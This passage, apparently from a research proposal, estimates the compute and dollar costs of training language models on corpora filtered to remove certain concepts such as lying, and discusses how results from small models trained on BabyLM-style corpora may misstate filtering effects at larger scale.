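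Training eight kinds of model five times each would take 40 runs, or 800,000 chip-hours, and cost $2.2 million to $2.8 million. The horse taboo and the arbitrary conventions could share these runs, because filtering them out removes so little text. Lying would need 35 more runs rather than 40, because it can reuse the five full-corpus models, and would add $1.9 million to $2.5 million. These figures leave out the classifier, the influence calculations and the people reading documents. Chip prices have also been changing, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus.

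Smaller models would be far cheaper. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a one-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens should need only about 105 hours. All 40 runs would cost roughly $12,000 to $15,000.

An even smaller option is the type of corpus used in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), which proposes using models that need little compute to test ways of reducing social bias during pretraining. These models learn from 100 million words, about as many as a 13-year-old has encountered. A strong language model could check every sentence in that corpus, which would allow a much better filter. But the corpus includes speech to children and children's books, in which adults often tell someone not to lie.

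Tests on small models can also overstate or understate the effect of filtering. When Sindlinger and colleagues trained on 68 million tokens, filtering lowered the score on "There are few cars" by 23 points, but with 5.6 billion tokens the drop was only 7. An experimenter with only the small model would have thought the filter worked well. For "himself", filtering did not lower the score of the small model, which had barely learned the pattern, but it lowered the large model's score by 25 points.

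It would therefore make sense to run the full design on small models of several sizes and see how the results change with size. The experimenter could then train large models on four texts: the full corpus, the corpus without direct evidence, the corpus without either kind of evidence, and the matching random control for the larger removal. With five repeats, that would cost about $1.1 million at the lower price.
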